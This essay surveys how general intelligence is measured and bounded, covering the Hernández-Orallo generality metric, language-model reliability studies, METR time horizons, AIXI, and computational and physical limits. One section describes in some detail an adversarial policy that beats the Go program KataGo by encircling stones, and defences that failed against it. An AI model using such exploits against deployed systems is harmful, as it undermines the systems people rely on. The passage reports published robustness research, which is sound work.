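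A partial order still allows some clear comparisons. A solver with abilities of 4 and 4 is better than one with 4 and 1, whatever weights anyone chooses. But the definition of general intelligence can't have a single maximum level of difficulty. Someone who says that a system solves everything up to level 4 has to mean level 4 on every scale, or give a separate limit for each. A system could be far above the human maximum in arithmetic and far below it in judging people, and there would be no fact about whether it is above or below the human level overall.

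## Whether a general problem-solver solves everything below its limit

People's abilities tend to build on one another, so someone who solves a hard problem can probably solve easier ones of the same kind. A teacher who has seen a pupil solve quadratic equations, for example, rarely checks that the pupil can add. If a solver's abilities don't build on one another in this way, an observer can know its limit without knowing which easier problems it will fail.

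Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021) developed a measure of this property in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a solver fully general only if it solves all tasks up to the same level of difficulty. A solver can therefore be fully general without being very capable, like an assistant who can do every simple errand but nothing harder.

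The definition also answers part of Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that finite systems have to specialise. A fully general solver specialises in easy problems. If all problems are equally common and equally valuable, this is the best use of limited resources, because easy problems take fewer resources to solve. In practice, some problems are often more common or more valuable than others, which is why some people spend fifteen years training as heart surgeons.

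### Capability, spread and generality

The measure starts from a success curve. For each level of difficulty *h*, ψ(*h*) is the share of problems at that level that the solver gets right, from 0 to 1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate everything else from this curve:

- Capability is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- The moment adds up the successes after multiplying each by its difficulty: M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*.
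- The expected difficulty of the successes is their average difficulty: H = M / Ψ.
- Spread is S = √((2H − Ψ) × Ψ), which equals √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1 / S.

Suppose a solver gets everything right up to level 5 and nothing beyond it. Its capability Ψ, the area under its curve, is 5, the level at which it stops. Its successes lie evenly between 0 and 5, so their average difficulty H is 2.5, half its capability. For any solver with a sharp cut-off like this, 2H − Ψ is zero, and so is the spread. Any other solver with the same capability fails some easier problems and solves some harder ones instead, which raises H and makes the spread positive.

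A patchy solver that gets half the problems right at every level from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, because half of 10 is 5. But the average difficulty of its successes is 5, so its spread is √((10 − 5) × 5), which is 5. The table adds two more solvers with the same capability.

| What the solver gets right | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
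| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| All at level 0, falling steadily to none at level 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.89 | 0.35 |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

The formula multiplies by capability so that a solver's spread doesn't change when its whole curve moves along the scale. If we add five easier levels and the patchy solver gets everything on them right, its capability rises to 10 but its spread stays at 5. A solver can therefore become more capable without becoming less general.

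Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that when the success curve has the smooth S-shape that comes from a bell curve, the spread is the bell curve's standard deviation. For example, a solver with a capability of 10 and a spread of 2 gets about 84% of problems right at level 8 and about 16% at level 12.

An observer can infer success on easier problems only for the solver with the sharp cut-off. If it solves a problem at level 4, it will solve every problem at levels 1, 2 and 3. The patchy solver's chance of solving a problem at level 1 is still 50%, even after it has solved one at level 9. The more capable of two fully general solvers can solve everything the other can, whereas two patchy solvers with identical curves might not have solved any of the same problems.

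The curve doesn't show why the patchy solver fails. The solver might be tossing a coin each time, or it might know all about geography and nothing about history. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, removes the element of luck by counting a problem as solved only if the solver's expected success reaches some threshold, such as 70%. By this standard, a solver that tosses a coin solves nothing, but one that knows geography and not history is as patchy as before. The second solver is also easier to work with, because someone who discovers the pattern can stop asking it about history.

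One solver can be more general than another even if its scores vary more between tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with an invented example in which two solvers each average 62.5% on six tests. The first scores either 50% or 75% on every test. The second gets full marks on three, 75% on one and nothing on the remaining two. The first solver missed every question of one particular kind, and those questions are spread across all six tests. Once the difficulties are known, the second solver is the more general of the two, because it did very well on the easier tests and failed only the hardest.

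How general a solver appears depends on the difficulty scale. Stretching or squeezing the scale without reordering the problems leaves a sharp cut-off sharp, but it changes the spread for solvers without one. Reordering the problems can change the result much more. In the extreme case, if someone rated the problems a particular rat can solve as easy and all others as hard, the rat would be fully general by definition. So the claim that a solver handles everything below its limit is informative only if the scale was set without looking at that solver's results.

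### People, rats and programs

Because difficulty scales have different units, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised measure of generality that runs from −1 to 1. A solver scores 1 if it solves everything below some difficulty and nothing above it, 0 if its success rate is the same at every difficulty, and −1 if it fails everything easy and solves everything hard. They calculated this measure for several groups of people, animals and programs.

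In one experiment, 496 people each tried 23 lattice mazes, in which they had to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The researchers based difficulty on features such as the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The mean normalised generality was 0.31, so people did better on the easier mazes, but not by a wide margin. Sixty-six people (13.31%) scored below zero, meaning that they did worse on the easier mazes. The researchers suggest that some people used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as always going for the nearest dots or staying near the middle. Some of the 66 may also have been unlucky, since each person tried only 23 mazes.

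For letter series, the researchers reused results from 48 people who had taken the C-test, which rates the difficulty of each series by Kt, and added 12 computer programs. The people's mean generality was 0.45, which is fairly high given that Kt isn't based on human results. Two of the programs, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could continue some difficult series built from such steps but failed simple ones built in another way.

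The data on object recognition came from an earlier study of 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. Each viewer saw a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second, and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. People were the most capable and the most general. On the least distorted pictures, people and monkeys always scored above 60%, where guessing would give 50%, but none of the networks did so consistently. These networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current image models.

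Ten rats took a memory test in which they had to tell a new scent from one they had already smelled. The test got harder as the number of earlier scents grew to about 70. Researchers often score such tests by counting how many correct choices a rat makes before its first mistake, which assumes that memory works perfectly up to some capacity and then fails. But the curves of the rats' accuracy against difficulty were nearly flat, with a mean normalised generality of 0.28. Accuracy began to fall long before any supposed capacity and kept falling well past it, so knowing a rat's capability doesn't help much in predicting whether it will recognise the fifth scent or the fiftieth.

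The paper also treats chess tournaments as tests and uses each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. At the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship in Reykjavik, the program Zappa won every match except a draw with Fute, which finished last and lost all its other matches.

These experiments also bear on whether solvers must give up generality to gain capability. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and thought this tendency was weaker among the most able. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested a related idea by correlating each solver's capability with its normalised generality. The correlation was 0.03 for the mazes, 0.36 for the people who did the letter series and 0.16 for the rats. It was 0.92 for object recognition, but that figure comes from only eight groups, and the researchers suspect the narrow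 range of difficulties produced it.

Of the 13 correlations between capability and generality in the researchers' summary, three were negative, and only one of those was sizeable, from 419 programs that sorted irises into three species. That correlation was −0.32 when the researchers rated each flower by how many of its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, but 0.11 when they rated it by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it. So the evidence doesn't suggest that solvers usually lose generality as they become more capable, and the one clear exception depends on how the flowers are rated.

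Most of these tests, however, cover only one kind of problem, and someone can be fully general at mazes but very bad at letter series. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialisation is about solvers that must both fold laundry and predict the shapes of proteins. To test it this way, we would need one difficulty scale that covers both tasks.

### Language models on easy and hard questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested several generations of models from three families on five kinds of task, including sums, anagrams and geography questions. It rated difficulty by features that people find hard, such as the number of carries in a sum. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, got more answers right overall, but much of the improvement was on harder questions, and the models still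 made mistakes on easy ones. Users could not trust the models completely in any range of difficulty. The newer models also declined fewer questions, and some of the extra answers they gave were plausible but wrong.

GPT-4 was among the newest models tested, so the study's error rates are out of date. The ADeLe study, which shares several authors with it, plotted later models' success rates against the level of demand on each of 18 scales. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, so that failures were less likely to have another cause. They defined a model's ability on that scale as the level at which it had a 50% chance of success.

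Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, on a scale that runs from 0 to 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model solves everything up to level 4.3. Its chance of success declines gradually as the level rises, so it is higher at level 3 than at level 4.3, and much higher at level 2. The model got 62% of these questions right. If an examiner repeated the level-5 questions hundreds of times, that figure would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success curve treats each level separately.

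Rating demands separately can also show that some questions that look easy are hard in another way. A puzzle that needs only simple logic may depend on an obscure fact about tax law, so someone who rated it for logic alone would think a model had failed at something trivial. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B would succeed at new tasks. How good that is depends on how often the models succeeded, because if a model got 80% of the questions right, always predicting success would be 80% accurate. The method also did better than its rivals on unfamiliar tasks, which is more useful evidence and suggests that a good part of the unevenness follows a pattern.

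According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on more demanding ones. Microsoft concludes that AI systems can reason, but only up to a point, and that ADeLe identifies where that point is. However, a model's success rate falls gradually as demands rise, so a user who needs 99% reliability would have to keep to tasks well below the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

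### How sharply success falls

METR's time horizons can show how gradually a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR publishes a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon, which are the times humans need for tasks that a model completes 50% and 80% of the time. The two horizons would be equal if a model completed everything up to its limit and nothing beyond. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, where β is the steepness of the curve. The 50% horizon is therefore four times as long when β is 1 and sixteen times as long when β is 0.5.

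Two models that METR tested in November 2025, on its original collection of tasks, differed noticeably in this respect.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | About 11 |

Opus 4.5 was well ahead of the OpenAI model on the 50% horizon but slightly behind on the 80% horizon. With these figures, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 28% for the OpenAI model. On a five-minute task, Opus 4.5 has a 91% chance and the OpenAI model 95%. The better model therefore depends on whether the user wants occasional success on long tasks or few mistakes on short ones.

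These estimates are rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR later changed its set of tasks, so these 80% horizons aren't comparable with the 50% horizons of newer models. OpenAI's success rates on its internal research tasks, a different set, also fall gradually as the tasks get longer.

A gentle slope could mean that models are erratic or that they have consistent gaps. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length showed both. Consistent gaps are in some ways worse for users than erratic failures, because trying again doesn't help, but users can learn to avoid them.

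### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A success curve averages over all the problems at each level, so it can hide a rare failure that someone could find on purpose. For example, the program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

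The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help.

The attacker is an easy opponent if we measure difficulty by results against everyone else, yet KataGo loses to it almost every time. A tester who picked opponents at random would probably never meet one that plays this way, so KataGo's success curve would look like a nearly perfect step, with a spread close to zero. The generality measure therefore predicts well how a solver will do on typical problems at each level, but not how it will do against someone who chooses problems to beat it.

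Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training KataGo on positions from the known attack, training it repeatedly against fresh attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. The defences worked against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. These results don't rule out a working defence, but they show that KataGo's developers couldn't fix the weakness just by adding examples of it to the training, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

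### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, in which AI starts out narrow, rises to the human level and then becomes superintelligent. The Go result looks bizarre on that model, since a program far better than the best professionals shouldn't lose to a trick that an amateur can learn. They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who describes present chatbots as "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some things and fall short of them at others.

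The philosophers think the human level is a poor marker. People keep moving it. For example, they stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. The marker also favours whatever humans happen to do well. The philosophers say that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and that nobody uses apes as the standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that no single scale of intelligence could be right, even one that made no reference to humans. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Turning this into one number requires deciding how much weight to give each goal and environment, a problem Majumdar and others have raised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think a better list of tasks would solve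 it.

They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either, because evolution didn't shape it and it has no body to feed. We should expect it to fail where we wouldn't. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make a classifier label a picture as something else entirely by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, whereas some critics had concluded that such programs never learned what the objects are.

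Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI systems' ridiculous mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that a few such mistakes don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

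The warning about IQ tests seems right, and it agrees with what happened to the letter-series programs. The comparison with optical illusions is less convincing when applied to KataGo. Someone who has had an illusion explained still sees it, but she knows to check with a ruler. A professional who lost several games to the same ring of stones would start watching for rings, whereas KataGo doesn't change how it plays. A blind spot matters much less if the solver can learn to work around it, particularly if the definition of general intelligence includes learning.

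How much an absurd mistake matters also depends on the claim being tested. One failure at level 1 refutes the claim that a system solves everything up to level 4, but it hardly affects the claim that the system is highly general. Critics who collect silly errors and enthusiasts who dismiss them are often arguing about different claims.

Even without a single scale, abilities can be measured on separate ones, which is roughly what ADeLe does. In an August 2026 article in Science, lead author Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues argue against judging AI by whether it reaches or exceeds the human level. They propose evaluating varied cognitive profiles instead, according to Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably approve, but they might add that someone still has to choose which abilities to include in the profile.

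### What correlated scores show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against the linear model is weak where it relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. Since Spearman, psychologists have repeatedly found positive correlations between people's scores on all sorts of mental tests. Spearman attributed these correlations to a common factor, which he called *g*.

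Language models show the same pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for much of the variation. This correlation allows Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* to describe each model with a single number.

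This is good evidence that AI abilities are related to each other. If one model beats another on ten benchmarks, it will probably beat it on an eleventh of a similar kind. But the factor describes differences between solvers, so it doesn't measure coverage, which is about what each solver can do. Suppose three models score 30%, 50% and 70% on a mathematics test, and 40%, 60% and 80% on a law test. The correlation is perfect, and it would still be perfect if the models had earned the same scores by getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. A question that all three models fail doesn't affect the correlation, however easy it is for people.

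Correlations between single questions would be better evidence of whether solvers have gaps. If every question correlated perfectly with every other, each solver would get either all of them right or all of them wrong, so nobody could have gaps. Real correlations are far from perfect. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong common factor can still include a few very specialised members. Conversely, some of the people in the maze experiment were very general, even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation.

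A common factor also depends on which solvers take the tests. Zhou and colleagues note that analyses of language models only a few months apart found different factors because new models had joined the sample. AI programs are also easy to copy, and adding a thousand copies of one that solves only one kind of hard problem would make it the typical solver and make all the others look odd. A solver's own success curve wouldn't change, as long as the difficulty scale isn't based on other solvers' results.

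Ranking programs by their results against one another can miss a weakness they share. Before 2022, such a ranking of Go programs would have put KataGo at or near the top and predicted most later games very well. It would not have revealed KataGo's weakness to encirclement, because other leading programs had the same weakness and none of them could exploit it.

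## The theoretical limit on problem-solving

A theoretical limit on problem-solving would be a standard that doesn't depend on which solvers exist. It could show how much better any solver could be, which comparing solvers with one another can't. The most ambitious attempt to define such a limit is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

### How AIXI chooses what to do

AIXI takes turns with an environment, like any agent in the Legg-Hutter set-up, and doesn't know which environment it is in. Genewein and colleagues explain how it deals with this, which comes down to four steps:

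1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in.
2. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity.
3. After each observation, it uses Bayes's rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that made the observation likely.
4. It finds the plan with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses with their current weights, and takes the plan's first action.

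Somebody also has to choose how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and there is no single right answer.

As a small example, suppose a machine has a red button and a blue button, and there are only three hypotheses about which button pays out. The table shows the probability of each hypothesis at the start and after AIXI has pressed red and received a reward.

| Hypothesis | Complexity | At the start | After red pays |
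|---|---|---|---|
| Red always pays | 2 bits | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| Blue always pays | 3 bits | 2/7 | 0 |
| Red pays on the first turn, blue from then on | 4 bits | 1/7 | 1/5 |

AIXI presses red first because red has a 5/7 chance of giving a reward. The reward rules out the second hypothesis, so AIXI presses red again. If red gives no reward this time, only the third hypothesis is left, and AIXI presses blue from then on.

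AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. If one button always gives a reward of 0.6, and another is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time, an agent with a single turn should press the first button. With ten turns, the expected total is 7.7 if the agent tries the unknown button first and 6 if it never does, so AIXI tries it.

An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its expected reward in ξ, the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward in ξ, so no agent can score higher under that weighting.

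Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments. If pressing the blue button always gives a reward, an agent that can only press blue finishes one reward ahead of AIXI. AIXI also starts with no knowledge, so a Finnish ten-year-old would beat it on the first day of a Finnish reading test. Genewein and colleagues say it is fair to compare AIXI with a method of learning, but not with a system that has already learned.

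### What is wrong with AIXI

No computer could run AIXI, however fast it was. Weighing AIXI's hypotheses exactly requires determining the output of infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without producing anything. This would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. AIXI's performance is therefore better than the best that computation and physics allow, though nobody knows by how much.

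AIXI also can't think of itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them can contain AIXI. It is like someone playing a video game, whose decisions come from outside the game. A robot that reasoned this way could study the computer in its chest without ever representing the idea that this computer does its thinking. AIXI couldn't suspect that its poker opponent was a second AIXI, either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others of their kind.

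A bad choice of weights can leave AIXI stuck forever, as Leike and Hutter prove with what they call a *dogmatic prior*. For any routine that a program could follow, they put most of the weight on the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as AIXI follows the routine, but that a single departure brings zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the routine, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary blend, so nothing AIXI observes can count against it. AIXI is like a villager who believes that leaving the village means certain death, and so never leaves to test the belief.

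If the threat has ten times the weight of everything else, departing from the routine is worth at most one eleventh of the maximum reward. AIXI will then follow any routine from which it expects more than a tenth of that maximum. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and keeps to a routine that gets only every third one right, which is worse than guessing at random. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward avoids this trap, because later punishments don't affect its choices.

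According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment. It can fail to do so if the weights it gives to possible environments are badly chosen, though extra exploration helps. In 2013 Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average results approach the best possible on any reference machine. But BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it predicts are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weak, because it compares the agent only with what is possible from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that gets itself locked in a cell meets the standard if it does as well as anyone could in a cell. Leike and Hutter leave open what optimal behaviour should mean for a general agent.

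### Versions that a computer could run

Hutter also designed AIXItl, which a computer could run. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl accepts a program only if it has a proof that the program never overestimates. It then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate.

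Each turn takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps. If the programs can be up to 60 bits long and run for a million steps, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about 13 days per turn. Forty moves of chess would take about a year and a half. Even then, 60 bits is less than eight characters of text, far too little for a good chess program. The choice of weights can also hurt this version. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

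Other versions save time by considering fewer hypotheses. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that estimated the value of its plans by sampling possible futures. It learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man by trial and error, but it lacked AIXI's guarantee across all computable environments.

Genewein and colleagues accept that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains. They suggest that training a large model to predict text from across the internet roughly approximates AIXI's predictions, and that developers could add planning. They call these arguments incomplete. They also compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine.

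### Limits from logic

A program that solved the halting problem would settle many famous questions in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception, so it halts only if the conjecture is false. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but his proof doesn't rule out determining it for this one.

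Kurt Gödel proved a related result in 1931. If a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers have no proof from them. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom creates a larger set with the same problem.

It can be hard to tell where such limits start to matter. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when they start on a blank tape. The slowest one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Nobody has done the same for six states. If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, a known machine with 745 states never halts, but those axioms aren't enough to prove that it never halts. The smallest number of states for which the axioms aren't enough is therefore somewhere between 6 and 745.

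These limits also apply to people if a program could in principle imitate a brain. Genewein and colleagues write that the assumption that programs can simulate all physical processes is widely accepted, though some dispute it. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no program can imitate.

### Limits from complexity

Many computable problems would still take far too long to solve. The central open question is whether P, the class of yes-or-no questions that programs can answer fairly quickly, equals NP, the class of questions for which programs can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. For example, if the question is whether a round trip through certain towns can be under 1,000 kilometres, a short enough route proves that it can. Many problems in NP seem to take exponential time, but nobody has proved that they must, as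 Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) explains.

Proofs that a problem is hard are rare and weak. One way to measure the work a problem requires is to count the logic gates a circuit needs to solve it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, for general circuits and problems such as checking whether a list contains a duplicate, researchers had proved only that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. It also reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a slightly stronger bound for the duplicate problem in an OpenAI preprint of November 2026. Specialists have yet to confirm that bound.

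Complexity theorists therefore often reason from assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used almost certainly turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* in 1999 about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition mentions three variables. Under the hypothesis, every program needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for the hardest cases with *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a faster method.

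*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, gives OpenAI's new bound. The exponent is now at most a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), instead of a fixed fraction of *n*. This eventually falls below *cn* for any *c* > 0, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it is still half of *n* when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

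OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. Fortnow hadn't verified the result himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats it as false.

Others are more cautious. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) makes one of its results conditional on OpenAI's theorem. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. In December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the refutations as claims. The Lean proof and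 the simpler proofs make a fatal error unlikely.

The practical consequences are small. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT until there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with about 1,800 digits. Fortnow points out that the new method doesn't help find the shortest round trip either, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP remains open. The new method also doesn't disprove the weaker assumption that no program can solve 3-SAT in about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.9. Brunner and colleagues show that researchers can still derive many lower bounds from that assumption.

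Even so, hundreds of studies had relied on a misplaced limit. Anyone who argues that a problem is beyond all possible solvers should therefore say whether the limit has been proved or only assumed.

Even a proved bound of this kind would apply only to the hardest input of each length, and practical problems are often much easier. In 2004 a team proved that it had the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible trips has about 99,000 digits, but the computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, as Eurasia Review reports. The team did not have to check most trips individually, because a proof that no trip can be shorter than a certain length covers them all. A solver can also settle for a nearly shortest route, which is usually much easier to find. Worst cases matter more when an opponent chooses the problem, as KataGo's attacker did.

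### Limits from physics

Genewein and colleagues name several physical limits on any solver. Three of them concern energy, speed and storage:

- *Landauer's principle* sets the least energy needed to erase a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.
- *Bremermann's limit* sets the fastest rate at which matter can process information, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram.
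- *The Bekenstein bound* sets the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a sphere with roughly the size and mass of a brain, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

A common estimate is that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, millions of times fewer than the erasures Landauer's principle would permit. But nobody knows how many bits the brain erases in each operation, and other estimates of its speed differ by factors of a hundred or more. In theory, a computer could also use less energy by running without erasing anything.

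The other two limits are much further away. Describing the brain's connections takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, and the Bekenstein bound allows nearly 10²⁷ times as many. A computer would have to use all the energy contained in its own mass to reach Bremermann's limit, and nobody knows how to build one that could.

Bremermann's limit rules out solving hard problems by blind search. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for the age of the universe, could perform about 2³⁰⁷ operations. Levin search would need more than that to find most programs longer than 307 bits (about 38 characters of text). Any physical solver that handles harder problems must therefore use some knowledge of their structure.

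### Waiting for experiments and missing information

Faster thinking doesn't speed up clinical trials, as Pinker pointed out to Deutsch. If a new drug takes one year of thought and nine years of trials, a researcher who thought infinitely fast would still need nine years. Genewein and colleagues say that simulation can't replace experiments on things like the weather, living organisms and economies, because nobody can simulate them precisely enough. They add that making things takes time too. A better researcher could still save years by choosing better hypotheses and running fewer trials. How many trials are necessary depends on the question, and nobody has a general formula.

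Some information is unavailable. Even a perfect reasoner cannot correctly predict the flips of a fair coin more than half the time on average. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, of which seven survive complete. If no copy of the others exists, no amount of intelligence could recover their exact words.

In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly, so the accuracy of the measurements limits how far ahead even the best possible forecaster can predict. If the error doubles every two days, making the measurements twice as accurate extends a useful forecast by only two days. Extending it by twenty days would require measurements about a thousand times as accurate.

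Opponents can also impose a limit. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. In Connect Four, for example, the first player can force a win, so the second player will lose to a perfect opponent however clever she is. There are also limits on how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data.

### A continuum that ends in AIXI

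In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, later revised), Genewein and colleagues argue that intelligence forms a continuum, with human-level AI somewhere along it, superintelligence further on, and AIXI at the end. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together.

Their main reason is that software can use extra computing power in ways that brains can't. It can run faster, hold more in working memory, and move to better hardware. It can also copy itself exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience directly. A software company could run a million copies of its best program. So even if no single system ever became cleverer than a person, a large group of fast copies might achieve far more than any group of people.

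Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because hardware performance grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. They don't predict that this growth will last, but a decade of it would multiply effective computing power by ten billion.

This is a good argument that human intelligence isn't a natural stopping point. The continuum itself is weaker evidence, because it shows only that higher scores exist, not that anyone can reach them. Nobody can place humans on it either, since the Legg-Hutter score is incomputable. Genewein and colleagues add that real systems may progress unevenly, becoming much better than people at some tasks while remaining worse at others.

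They also discuss an obstacle that one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they may be unable to form concepts that no human has formed. As a thought experiment, they imagine training a modern model on the same amount of text, but only with science from before Newton, and consider it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity. That seems right, but no single person from that period could have done so either. Humanity reached the theory through centuries of experiments, and the thought experiment doesn't show what a group of AI systems could do if they could run experiments too.

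On Google DeepMind's podcast, Shane Legg argued that human intelligence is not the upper limit, comparing the hardware of a brain with that of a data centre.

| | Brain | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | About 200 megawatts |
| Weight | About 1.4 kilograms | Thousands of tonnes |
| Signals on one channel | Up to a few hundred a second | Billions a second |
| Speed of signals | About 30 metres a second | Close to the speed of light |

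The data centre is ahead by a factor of roughly a million or more in every row. Legg concludes that human intelligence can't be the upper limit of what is possible. The data centre's size needn't slow it down, because a signal travelling at the speed of light crosses a building 300 metres wide in about a microsecond, while a signal in a brain takes about 5 milliseconds to cross it.

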